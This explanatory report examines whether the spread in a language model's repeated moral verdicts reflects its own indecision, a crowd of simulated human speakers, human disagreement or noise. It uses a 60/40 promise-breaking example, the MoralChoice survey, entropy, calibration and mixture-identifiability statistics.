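# Whether a language model's spread of moral verdicts shows its own indecision or simulated human disagreement

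## What is a spread of moral verdicts, and what could it mean?

A language model that is asked the same moral question many times will often give different answers. Researchers now survey models about right and wrong much as pollsters survey people, and repeating a question gives them a distribution of answers, such as "permissible" and "wrong". The spread is how far that distribution is from giving the same answer every time. It is easy to measure but hard to interpret, mainly because a model is not obviously a single respondent. A person who says yes one day and no the next is probably undecided, but a model's mixed answers might instead come from disagreement among the many people whose writing it learned from.

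This report uses one example throughout. A user describes a promise and asks whether breaking it would be permissible or wrong. The user does this in 100 separate conversations, with the same wording each time, and the model has no access to the earlier ones. The model answers "permissible" 60 times and "wrong" 40 times.

### How a model arrives at a verdict

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the prompt demands a one-word answer, a single draw determines the verdict. The verdict distribution is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer to one moral question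 under fixed conditions. Some developers let users see token probabilities, which allows a researcher to read the distribution from a single run. A distribution obtained this way is called the log-probability distribution. Otherwise, the researcher has to estimate the distribution by asking the question many times and counting the answers.

Counting answers gives only a rough estimate of a verdict's probability. If 60 out of 100 answers give the same verdict, the 95% confidence interval for its true probability is about 50% to 69%.

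The operator also chooses a temperature, a number that divides the scores before the software turns them into probabilities. At temperature 1, the draw uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures widen the favoured answer's lead, and higher ones narrow it. With a one-token verdict, a 60/40 split at temperature 1 becomes roughly 69/31 at temperature 0.5 and 55/45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model answers "permissible" 100 times out of 100. Since the same model can produce all of these spreads, a spread is hard to interpret without its temperature.

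This is more complicated for the many current models that write out some reasoning before they answer. Once the reasoning is written, the verdict may be nearly certain, with the spread arising because different runs produce different reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models on the same scenarios with and without this step. Reasoning introduced disagreement between the models on a small number of scenarios where they had agreed without it.

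The usual measure of spread is entropy. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two. The promise example comes to 0.971 bits. That is nearly the maximum, although the model gave one answer half as often again as the other, because the curve is very flat around the middle: an 80/20 split still has 0.722 bits, and only at 95/5 does the figure fall to 0.286. Entropy is also blind to direction, so a model at 60/40 and a model at 40/60 get the same number. Some papers use natural logarithms (0.673 for the same split) or divide by the maximum, and their figures need converting before anyone compares them.

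The meaning of a spread also depends on the kind of model that gave the answers. A base model has had only its initial training, in predicting text from sources such as web pages, books and forum threads. When given a question, it continues the document, perhaps with a reply or with more questions. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies, until it answers as a fairly consistent character.

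Post-training tends to narrow the range of what a model produces. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of one open model, Qwen3-14B, on 200 factual questions with ten answers to each. The base version's ten answers fell into 9.26 distinct groups on average, and the post-trained version's into 3.58. The gap is large, but the questions were not moral ones, and the grouping relied on shared pairs of words, so two answers with the same content in different words could count as two groups. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the examples used in post-training, which cover a narrower range of content than the original training text. According to work reviewed in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), raising the temperature cannot recover the lost variety. A 60/40 split in verdicts may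 therefore arise quite differently in a base model than in an assistant.

### Four readings of the 60/40 split

On the own-uncertainty reading, all 100 answers come from one speaker, either the model itself or the assistant character it plays. That speaker has not settled the question, and the 60/40 split reflects its lean towards "permissible". This reading assumes that the speaker answers at random in proportion to its confidence. A person who thinks it 60% likely that breaking the promise is permissible, if forced to pick, would sensibly answer "permissible" every time, not 60 times in 100. People don't usually answer in proportion to their confidence, but a model sampled at temperature 1 might.

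The simulated-speakers reading starts from how base models learn. The next words of a text depend on who is writing it, so a model that predicts them well has to learn how different sorts of people write and what they think. On this reading, the model imitates some person, or persona, in each fresh conversation, even though the prompt names none. In sixty conversations it imitated someone who sees nothing wrong with breaking the promise, and in forty it imitated someone who thinks it is wrong. Each of those hundred people may be sure of their verdict, and the 60/40 split measures how often the model produces each sort of person.

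Contestedness is how divided a stated human population is on a question, and the third reading takes the spread to be a copy of it. On this reading, if 60% of the population would call this promise permissible, the model has learned that proportion. The claim has no definite content until someone names the population, since American adults, the users of one web forum and a team of paid annotators may split quite differently. It also doesn't specify a mechanism. The right proportions could come from simulated speakers who appear as often as their real counterparts, or from a single speaker whose confidence happens to match the polls. The third reading is therefore compatible with either own uncertainty or simulated speakers, although those two are rivals to each other.

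A spread can also come from noise, which is variation caused by features with no bearing on the promise, such as the order of the options, the wording or the sampling settings. Noise of this kind can explain why the split in the example is 60/40 rather than some other ratio. If the prompt lists "permissible" first and the model favours whichever option comes first, swapping the two might change the split to 45/55. But it cannot explain why one conversation differs from the next, because the prompt is the same in all 100.

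These readings can be true at the same time, in different proportions. Suppose that in 80 of the conversations the assistant character answers and is evenly torn, giving 40 answers each way, while in the other 20 the model writes like an advice columnist who sees no problem. The total is 60 to 40. If the public also happens to divide 60 to 40, the split matches how contested the question is as well. Many other mixtures give the same total, and no number of further answers of the same kind would distinguish them.

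### MoralChoice: an early measurement

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early large measurement of such spreads in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They built a survey called MoralChoice and gave it to 28 models in May and June 2023. These models, which included GPT-4 and the first Claude models, are now outdated. All 28 had some form of post-training, so the survey provides no evidence about base models.

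Each MoralChoice scenario is a short situation with two possible actions. The scenarios draw on ten rules of common morality from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and, conveniently for the present example, "do not break your promises". In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios one action is plainly better: a driver either slows down for a pedestrian or runs him over. GPT-4 drafted these, and three human annotators per scenario checked that one action really was clearly preferable. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios both actions have something against them, as when a dying mother in constant pain asks for help with suicide. The researchers wrote 100 of these by hand, had an older OpenAI model produce 2,000 more in the same style, and weeded out the bad ones. (The paper gives a total of 1,767, which doesn't match its own counts; *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which reuses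 the set, gives 1,367.)

In MoralChoice's high-ambiguity set, annotators marked which rules each action breaks, but were not asked which action they preferred. "High ambiguity" is therefore the researchers' own judgement. The dataset cannot test whether models' splits reproduce human disagreement, because it has no human splits to compare them with.

The basic quantity in the survey is the action likelihood, the total probability of all the token sequences that express a choice of a given action. "A" and "I would choose A" therefore count together. Nobody can list all such sequences, and several of the companies did not reveal token probabilities, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated the likelihood by sampling answers at temperature 1, each in a fresh context, and sorting them into actions with matching rules. They put every scenario in six forms, using three templates with the actions in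 both orders. The templates asked the model to pick A or B, to repeat the preferred option word for word, or to say yes or no to preferring one action over the other. Each model answered each form ten times for high-ambiguity scenarios and five times for low-ambiguity ones, giving 60 and 30 answers per scenario.

From these they computed the entropy within each form, averaged over the six, and the entropy of the pooled answers. Their measure of question-form consistency is 1 minus the average divergence of each form's distribution from the pooled one (they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are). When all forms have equal weight, it follows from the definitions that

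pooled entropy = average entropy within forms + (1 − consistency)

and this identity makes the method useful here, because it splits a spread into a part that comes from the form of the question and a part that remains when the form is fixed. Go back to the promise, and suppose the 60/40 were a pooled figure from two orders of the options: 80/20 with "permissible" first, 40/60 with "wrong" first. The average entropy within orders is 0.846 bits, so of the total 0.971 bits only 0.125 come from the order. If the two orders had given 100/0 and 20/80 instead, the pooled split would still be 60/40, but 0.610 bits would come from the order. The separation depends on sampling at a temperature above zero. In a check with other settings, Scherrer and colleagues found that always taking the likeliest token pushes the entropy within forms to zero, so that whatever spread is left comes entirely from the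 forms.

On low-ambiguity scenarios, most models gave most of their probability to the commonsense action. The exceptions often involved games and sport. In one scenario from *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024), a basketball player can fake a foul to gain a free throw, and 11 of the 28 models chose to fake it. The smallest models had wide spreads even on these easy cases, for two reasons that pooled entropy alone does not distinguish. Three small OpenAI models answered each question form firmly but contradicted themselves from one form to another. The small Google and BigScience models were uncertain within each form, though their answers were consistent across forms.

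Most models had wide spreads on high-ambiguity scenarios, as the researchers had expected, but seven did not, including GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2. Their pooled entropy averaged 0.7 bits, which Scherrer and colleagues describe as a split of about 80/20. This is only a rough guide, because the same average could come from a model that always gives the same answer on three scenarios in ten and splits evenly on the rest. Four of the seven also agreed closely with one another. The correlation across scenarios was at least 0.75 between any two of them, while none correlated above 0.28 with any member of a group made up mostly of open models. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave the four their shared leanings, but they did not test this in the survey.

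This approach removes one kind of noise, which was a real advance, but it assumes which of the four readings applies to the spread that remains. Scherrer and colleagues say they treat models as survey respondents, not as simulators of people. Shi and Scherrer describe a model that is consistent across question forms but uncertain within them as one that "expresses no strong opinion". They use certainty to mean how reliably a model picks an action, not how confident its answers sound. A model that produced sixty confident speakers for one action and forty for the other, under every form of the question, would therefore get the same description.

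Two details of the procedure also affect the numbers. The researchers instructed the models not to begin with "I cannot", which ruled out the reply that might come most naturally to an undecided speaker. When a model gave no valid answer to a form, they assigned a likelihood of 0.5, the widest possible spread. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and some of the small models refused relatively often on the high-ambiguity set.

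MoralChoice is still in use. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) chose it partly because its dilemmas are new, unlike trolley problems, which may have appeared many times in a model's training data. A public dataset tends to lose that advantage as it ages. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reads the action probabilities directly from the model's output scores instead of sampling responses.

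Some more recent assistants give the same verdict on everyday conflicts nearly every time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected repeated verdicts on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On a scale from 0 to 1, mean entropy was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. We can't tell from these figures whether spreads have narrowed since 2023, because the dilemmas and answer options differ from those of MoralChoice. They do suggest that for assistants like these a 60/40 split is unusual and occurs in hard cases. A narrow spread also doesn't guarantee that a verdict will stay the same when the question is reworded. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked four models 300 subjective questions,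 200 of them from MoralChoice, and then paraphrased the questions. They discarded 155 questions because at least one model's stance changed with the paraphrase.

### Confidence or human variation?

The ambiguity in these numbers also arises outside moral questions. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers on language systems had interpreted the same predictive distribution in two ways. Some took it as model confidence, a sign of how likely the model is to be right. Others took it as human label variation, a forecast of how often people would choose each answer. It is a position paper with no experiments and is mainly about text classifiers, which assign labels such as "hate speech" to passages, but both interpretations also apply to moral verdicts.

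Write f(k; x) for the probability that the model gives to answer k on question x, and Y for the answer that the data record. For model confidence the criterion is calibration:

Pr(Y = the model's top answer | its top probability is q) = q, for every q

Gather all the questions on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.6, and that favourite should be correct on 60% of them. For human label variation the criterion is

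Pr(Y = k | X = x) = f(k; x), for every answer k and each question x

so if the model gives "permissible" 0.6 on this particular promise, 60% of the relevant people should say "permissible" about this particular promise. Calibration is a statement about averages over many questions, and matching human variation has to succeed on every question separately.

Because of that difference, a model can meet the calibration criterion and fail the other. Suppose a model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.7 on every question in a set. On half the questions everyone agrees that the act is permissible, and on the other half only 40% of people do. If each question is scored against the answer of one person picked at random, the model's top answer is correct 70% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But on every question, 0.7 is the wrong proportion of people who consider the act permissible.

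A model can match the split in human verdicts exactly and still be miscalibrated, depending on what counts as correct. Suppose that people split 60/40 in favour of "permissible" on each of 100 questions, and that the model assigns the same probabilities. The model is calibrated if the correct answer to each question is the verdict of one randomly chosen person. But many datasets settle disagreement by majority vote and record only the winning verdict. The model's preferred answer is then correct on all 100 questions, so its stated confidence of 0.6 is much too low, even though it matches the human split.

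Moral questions pose a deeper problem because they have no agreed answer key. To call a model calibrated about broken promises, someone has to decide which broken promises are wrong, either by adopting a moral theory or by counting people's opinions. Counting opinions turns the test of confidence into another test of agreement with people. Matching human variation avoids this problem because it needs only a population for comparison, and it is the precise version of the copy-of-contestedness reading. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) measures this match by sampling a model as many times as there are human judgments on a dilemma and comparing the two shares of "acceptable". Model confidence is closest to own uncertainty but requires less, since it concerns a record of hits and misses. Any mechanism with the right record would qualify, including a crowd of simulated speakers.

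Baan and colleagues think that ordinary training gives more reason to read a model's probabilities as variation among people than as the model's own uncertainty. Training fits a single set of parameters to the data without representing doubt about whether that set is right, so without special measures there is little reason to expect the probabilities to express such doubt. They may reflect human variation, but only as far as the data recorded it, and most datasets keep one label per item. The paper links model confidence to epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could remove, and human variation to aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not. Baan and colleagues recommend using the predictive distribution to represent human variation and building something separate, perhaps a second model trained to predict errors, to judge whether the first model is right. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026)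 summarises recent work on annotation as finding that model distributions partly match human disagreement, to a degree that differs between models.

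## Can one set of answers tell many confident speakers from one undecided speaker?

With only one answer from each conversation, it cannot, however many conversations there are. Let q be the probability that the speaker in a given conversation answers "permissible". If one undecided speaker gives all the answers in the promise example, q is 0.6 every time. If confident speakers give them, q is 1 in 60% of conversations and 0 in the other 40%. Speakers who lean one way without being sure have values in between, and a crowd can contain any mixture of these. Whatever the mixture, the probability that a new conversation produces "permissible" is

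Pr("permissible") = E[q] = p

where E[q] is the average of q over all the speakers the model might produce. The conversations are independent of one another, so a particular run of n answers that contains k "permissible" verdicts has probability

pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The only fact about the crowd in the formula is its average, p. Two crowds with the same average are therefore equally likely to produce any given set of answers, so no analysis of the answers can favour one crowd over the other. Statisticians say the crowd is not identifiable from this kind of data, because no amount of it would be enough to tell the two crowds apart.

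Reading the token probabilities directly doesn't help, because they give only the exact value of p. Adding a third verdict such as "it depends" doesn't help either, because each speaker then has three probabilities, and the data show only the average of each across speakers.

One might still expect a crowd of confident speakers to produce more erratic totals than a single undecided one. In batches of 100 conversations, though, the number of "permissible" answers has a variance of 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 in both cases. For a single answer, coded as 1 or 0, the variance splits as

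p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

The first term on the right measures how undecided the speakers are, and the second measures how much they differ from one another. For the undecided speaker, the first term is 0.24 and the second is zero. These values are reversed for the confident speakers, but we can observe only the total, which is 0.24 in both cases.

Psychologists have faced the same ambiguity. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, gives each test-taker a probability of answering a given question correctly. Holland (1990) discusses the history of two interpretations of that probability. On the "stochastic subject" interpretation, it is one person's chance of answering correctly, since the same person might answer differently on another occasion. On the random-sampling interpretation, it is the share of people with the same ability who would answer correctly.

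### Two answers from each conversation

A second answer from the same conversation can help distinguish many confident speakers from one undecided speaker. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use the example of a program that gives each X-ray in a group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the opinions split evenly in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors agree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and every time if they are clear. In the moral case, the conversation corresponds to the scan, and the second answer to the second opinion.

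Suppose that the same speaker gives both answers, and that the second doesn't depend on the first in any other way. A speaker with probability q then says "permissible" twice with probability q² and "wrong" twice with probability (1 − q)². Averaging over the crowd gives

Pr(the two answers agree) = E[q²] + E[(1 − q)²] = p² + (1 − p)² + 2Var(q)

so the variance of q, which a single answer could not reveal, now affects something observable. The table gives the results for three crowds. In the last of them, 62.5% of speakers say "permissible" with probability 0.9 and 37.5% with probability 0.1, which again averages to 0.6.

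| Speakers | Both "permissible" | One of each | Both "wrong" | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undecided speaker (always 0.6) | 36% | 48% | 16% | 52% | 0 |
| Confident speakers (60% at 1, 40% at 0) | 60% | 0% | 40% | 100% | 1 |
| Leaning speakers (62.5% at 0.9, 37.5% at 0.1) | 51% | 18% | 31% | 82% | 0.625 |

The last column is the within-conversation correlation:

ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p))

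Var(q) divided by p(1 − p) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between speakers. For the leaning speakers, this is 0.15 / 0.24 = 0.625.

Agreement alone is a poor guide, because it also depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. On an easier question, a single speaker who says "permissible" with probability 0.9 agrees with itself 82% of the time, as often as the leaning speakers do on the promise. The correlation corrects for this, and is 0 for the single speaker and 0.625 for the leaning ones.

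The correlation also measures how much the first answer helps predict the second. With the leaning speakers, the chance that the second answer is "permissible" is 85% if the first was "permissible" and 22.5% if it was "wrong". The difference, 62.5 percentage points, equals the correlation. With the undecided speaker, the chance is 60% in both cases, so the first answer doesn't help. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build a training method on this idea. They compare a model to a student who can peek at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material. Their method trains a model on pairs of answers and measures how much seeing one answer changes its prediction of the other. They prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, its predicted covariance between the two answers equals the variance of the true probabilities among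 the cases it cannot distinguish.

The calculation requires the two answers to be independent once the speaker is fixed, which is hard to arrange with a language model. If a user asks about the promise twice in a row, the model computes its second answer from text that includes the first, and it may repeat that answer just for consistency. A researcher can instead let the model write some opening text, copy the conversation at that point, and ask the question once in each copy, so that neither copy contains the other's answer.

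This design depends on the opening text, because conversations with the same prompt differ only in their sampled tokens. Before the first token is sampled, nothing distinguishes one conversation's speaker from another's. Two copies made at that point are two fresh conversations, and their answers will have a correlation of zero whichever reading is right. Likewise, if the model gives a one-word verdict with no text before it, the verdict itself is the first thing that could settle who is speaking.

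Confident speakers also produce a correlation only if each one persists from one answer to the next. A model that imitated a new confident person for each answer would produce a correlation of zero, just as an undecided speaker would. A correlation near zero is therefore evidence against confident speakers who persist through a conversation, but not against confident speakers in general. Finding out whether speakers persist requires experiments.

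### How many conversations this takes

If the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured in n pairs of answers has a standard error of about 1/√n. A test at the usual 5% significance level then has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of ρ when

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / ρ² ≈ 7.85 / ρ²

Detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 800 paired conversations. Such a correlation would be easy to miss by eye, since in the promise example it raises agreement only from 52% to 56.8%. A correlation of 0.2 takes about 200 pairs, and one of 0.05 takes more than 3,000. About 20 pairs would be enough to detect the leaning speakers in the table.

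Taking more answers from each conversation reduces the total number needed. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and by a rough calculation, 30 conversations with ten answers each (300 answers) would detect a correlation of 0.1 about as reliably as 800 conversations with two each (1,600 answers). Ahdritz and colleagues point out that researchers can query a trained model as often as they like, whereas repeated observations are impossible in some fields, since a patient's health outcome happens only once.

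Pooling answers to different moral questions can create a false correlation. Suppose one undecided speaker says "permissible" with probability 0.9 on one question and 0.3 on another. Its paired answers have a correlation of zero on each question. If a researcher pools the pairs from both questions equally, the overall split is 60/40 and the agreement rate is 70%, which implies a correlation of 0.375, all of it due to the difference between the questions. The same happens if the wording varies between conversations but stays the same within each. The researcher must therefore calculate the correlation separately for each question and wording before averaging.

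### Recovering the crowd

A clear correlation shows that the conversations differ in some hidden respect, but not what the speakers are like. Suppose a researcher finds a 60/40 split and a correlation of 0.625. The crowd in the table, with speakers at 0.9 and 0.1, would produce these figures. So would a crowd in which 12 of 17 speakers (about 71%) say "permissible" with probability 0.85 and the other 5 are certain that breaking the promise is wrong. The two crowds have the same average and variance, so they produce identical proportions of paired answers, although only the second has fully confident members.

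Two answers per conversation give two numbers, p and Var(q), but a crowd with two kinds of speaker has three unknowns, namely the two probabilities and the share of speakers who have the first. A third answer per conversation gives the missing number. Exactly one of the three answers is "permissible" in 10.8% of conversations if the speakers are at 0.9 and 0.1, but in only 4.1% if they are at 0.85 and 0. About 100 conversations would usually be enough to tell these two crowds apart.

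When answers are yes or no, asking k times in each conversation reveals only the averages of q, q² and so on up to qᵏ across the crowd, as Ye and Bickel (2021) explain in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*. Henry Teicher showed in 1963 that if the crowd contains m different values of q, recovering all of them and their shares takes 2m − 1 answers per conversation. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* that 2m − 1 answers are enough for any type of answer, with no assumptions about the speakers. They also proved that this number cannot be lowered in general, because for every m there is some crowd that 2m − 2 answers fail to identify.

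m counts different probabilities, not different people, so a thousand simulated people who all say "permissible" with probability 0.9 count as one kind of speaker. Two kinds of speaker need three answers per conversation, five kinds need nine, and a hundred kinds need 199.

Even this guarantee assumes a limit on how many kinds of speaker the crowd contains. Vandermeulen and Scott call a crowd identifiable when no other crowd with the same number of kinds of speaker, or fewer, would produce the same data, but a crowd with more kinds might. According to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022), if a crowd has m kinds of speaker, 2m answers rule out rival crowds with any number of kinds. Two kinds of speaker therefore need four answers instead of three. This matters for language models because nobody knows in advance how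 many kinds of speaker a model might produce.

Offering more than two verdicts can considerably reduce the number of answers needed per conversation. With ten kinds of speaker, the researcher needs 19 yes/no answers, but five answers can be enough on a five-point scale from "clearly wrong" to "clearly permissible". Five are enough if, among any five kinds of speaker, no one's answer probabilities are a weighted combination of the other four's, with negative weights allowed. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher show that this condition holds with probability one if the speakers' probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

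A researcher can avoid guessing the number of kinds of speaker by asking the question many times in each conversation and plotting each conversation's share of "permissible" answers. Ye and Bickel show that the plot's error, averaged over the range of possible shares, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the number of answers per conversation. Quadrupling k should therefore halve the upper bound on the error.

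The two extreme cases are much easier to identify. A speaker's two answers can disagree only if the speaker is less than certain, so if no pair ever disagrees, every speaker's q must be 0 or 1. If the correlation between paired answers is exactly zero, every speaker must have the same q. Pairs of answers are therefore enough, in principle, to recognise a crowd of fully confident speakers or a single undecided one. In *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations*, Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott (2020) describe a more general condition under which pairs suffice. For yes/no answers from two kinds of speaker, only complete certainty on opposite sides meets it. They consider the 2m − 1 bound "probably pessimistic" for practical work.

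### An undecided speaker who sticks to a choice

All these methods recover the distribution of q, but an undecided speaker and a crowd of confident ones can produce the same distribution. An undecided speaker might pick a verdict at random at the start of each conversation, with 60/40 odds, and then stick to it. If a user asks about the promise ten times per conversation, this speaker says "permissible" all ten times in 60% of conversations and "wrong" all ten times in the other 40%. A crowd of confident speakers split 60/40, with one answering in each conversation, gives the same results. The correlation between answers within a conversation is 1 in both cases, so even asking a hundred times per conversation would not tell the two apart.

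This is an instance of a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher relate to their own setting. De Finetti proved that if the joint probabilities of an infinite series of answers don't depend on the order of the answers, the series behaves as if someone had first drawn a value of q and then sampled each answer independently with that probability. The answers can therefore be described as a crowd's whether or not the model is imitating a crowd.

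Copying the conversation, as described above, partly solves this problem. If the speaker picks a verdict only when asked, the two copies will pick separately and often disagree. But the speaker may already have chosen in the opening text. A model that reasons before answering could begin with no settled view and reach "permissible" in that text. Both copies would then give the same verdict, and the correlation would be high.

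### Asking about something else

A second moral question can distinguish an undecided speaker who sticks to a choice from a crowd of confident speakers. Suppose the user also asks whether it is permissible to lie to spare a friend's feelings, and the answers again split 60/40. In the crowd, 60% of the speakers judge actions by their consequences and consider both the lie and the broken promise permissible. The other 40% think that promises and honesty are binding and consider both wrong. The undecided speaker picks its verdicts on the promise and the lie separately.

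For the crowd, the two verdicts match in every conversation, with both "permissible" in 60% and both "wrong" in 40%. For the undecided speaker, both are "permissible" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of conversations and both are "wrong" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they match in only 52%. The table adds two other speakers for comparison, an undecided one who answers afresh every time and an agent torn between two moral theories.

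| How the answers arise | Same verdict when the promise question is repeated | Same verdict on the promise and the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided speaker, answers afresh every time | 52% | 52% |
| Undecided speaker, picks separately for each question and sticks to it | 100% | 52% |
| Confident speakers of two kinds | 100% | 100% |
| One agent torn between two theories, adopts one per conversation | 100% | 100% |

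Statisticians analyse answers of this kind with latent class models, which assume that each respondent belongs to an unobserved class and that answers to different questions are independent within a class. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, worked out how many questions it takes to recover the classes. Two questions are not enough, because the proportions of the four combinations of verdicts add up to 1 and so supply only three independent numbers. Two classes have five unknowns: the size of the first class, and the probability of "permissible" in each class on each question. Answers to two questions can show that verdicts are correlated, as in the example, but many different pairs of classes would produce the same proportions.

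With three questions, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, and the classes can be recovered. For r classes, Allman and colleagues show that

2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

yes/no questions are enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Three or four classes need at most five questions, and a hundred classes need at most 15. This is a great improvement on the 199 answers it would take to recover a hundred kinds of speaker from one question repeated. It makes sense that different questions are more efficient, since two people who are equally likely to excuse a broken promise may disagree about many other things.

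Having more independent numbers than unknowns is not always enough to identify the classes. Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four yes/no questions. It has 15 independent numbers and 14 unknowns, but infinitely many sets of classes produce the same answers. Their own result also has exceptions, such as two classes that give the same answers to everything, but these have probability zero if the class probabilities come from a continuous distribution. The result also assumes that the number of classes is known, which it would not be for a language model.

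If people's views on promises have little to do with their views on eating meat, a crowd of confident speakers would show no correlation between those two questions either. A low correlation is therefore informative only for questions on which people's views are correlated, which a researcher would need a human survey to establish. A high correlation can also mislead if the model sees its earlier answers. After calling the broken promise permissible, it may call the lie permissible too, to match its first answer. Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation avoids this.

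### One agent torn between two theories

Correlations between answers to different questions do not distinguish the last two rows of the table. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that consequences alone decide what is right, and 40% confident that promises and honesty are binding. At the start of each conversation, it picks one of these theories, with probability equal to its confidence in that theory, and applies it to every question. The spread in its answers reflects its own uncertainty about morality, yet the answers are the same as those of the confident speakers.

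The equivalence holds for any number of questions and any number of repetitions. Let T stand for whatever varies from one conversation to the next, with the value 1 in 60% of them and 2 in the rest. For any list of answers,

Pr(answers) = 0.6 × Pr(answers | T = 1) + 0.4 × Pr(answers | T = 2)

This formula describes simulated speakers if T is the person the model imitates, and the torn agent if T is the theory the agent has adopted. Both interpretations give the same probability for every possible set of answers, as long as each kind of person would answer each question the same way as an agent using the corresponding theory. A latent class analysis would correctly find two classes in a ratio of 60 to 40, but it wouldn't show whether they are people or theories.

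Strong correlations between questions are therefore evidence against an undecided speaker who answers afresh each time, and against one who picks separately for each question. They don't rule out a speaker who is undecided about which moral theory to apply.

Any case against the single undecided speaker has to rest partly on how plausible such a speaker is. Switching between moral theories at random and giving each answer in proportion to one's confidence in it are both odd ways to handle moral uncertainty, but a model that samples its text might do either.

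Questions outside morality would provide better evidence. A simulated person has an age, an occupation and perhaps a religion, while an agent who switches moral theories has no reason to change any of these. If the model's verdicts on promises correlated with the home town it claimed in the same conversation, two moral theories could explain the data only if each theory were tied to a particular home town.

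## How much of the spread is noise?

Suppose the model answers the question about the promise with "permissible" 90 times out of 100 when that option is listed first, but only 30 times out of 100 when "wrong" is listed first. A researcher who uses both orders equally and pools the answers gets a 60/40 split, which the model produces under neither order.

The noise has to be estimated first because the estimate can rule out some explanations of the spread. A simulated speaker who is sure that breaking the promise is permissible would say so in either order, so such speakers can account for at most 30% of conversations. Speakers who are sure that it is wrong can account for at most 10%. Unless the order also changes who is speaking, at least 60% of conversations come from speakers who are unsure, so the spread cannot come from a crowd of confident people split 60/40.

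Averaging over orders balances the bias, but it doesn't recover the answer the model would give without it. Suppose the bias multiplies the odds of whichever option comes first by a fixed factor. The odds of "permissible" are 9 to 1 in one order and 3 to 7 in the other, so the odds without the bias are

√(9 × 3/7) ≈ 1.96

or about 66/34, and the factor is about 4.6. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a published method, PriDe, that works on a similar principle. It estimates a model's preference for particular option letters from a few reordered questions, then removes that preference from its other answers.

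### Labels, wording, context and temperature

Option letters are themselves a source of noise. According to the review of earlier work in *GYROval* (2026), preferences for a letter such as "A" matter more than preferences for a position, and researchers agree that the bias is large but not on its direction. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that the usual scores don't separate how often answers change when the options are reordered from which way those changing answers lean. A model that changes its answer often and slightly favours "A" can get the same score as one that changes rarely but almost always towards "A". In the promise case, the first model's split is less trustworthy because its answers depend more on the order.

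Yes/no questions avoid letters but introduce a bias towards one of the two words. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias towards "No" in all the models it tested, though larger and post-trained models usually had less bias across question types. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models were strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no", including current reasoning models. Asking both whether an act is permissible and whether it is wrong reveals this bias. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time to "Is it permissible?" and 60% of the time to "Is it wrong?", its bias towards "yes" is 20 points, and its corrected split on the promise is 60% permissible and 40% wrong.

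Rewording a question can shift the split between verdicts in either direction, which is why MoralChoice measured consistency across question forms. The effect of irrelevant context is harder to average out, because an unpleasant anecdote before the question may shift most verdicts the same way.

Temperature changes how much of the spread appears to come from the order. The table shows the example above at four temperatures, assuming a one-word verdict.

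| Temperature | "Permissible" when listed first | "Permissible" when listed second | Average | Entropy due to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 0.5 | 99% | 16% | 57% | 0.63 bits |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 bits |
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 57% | 0.09 bits |

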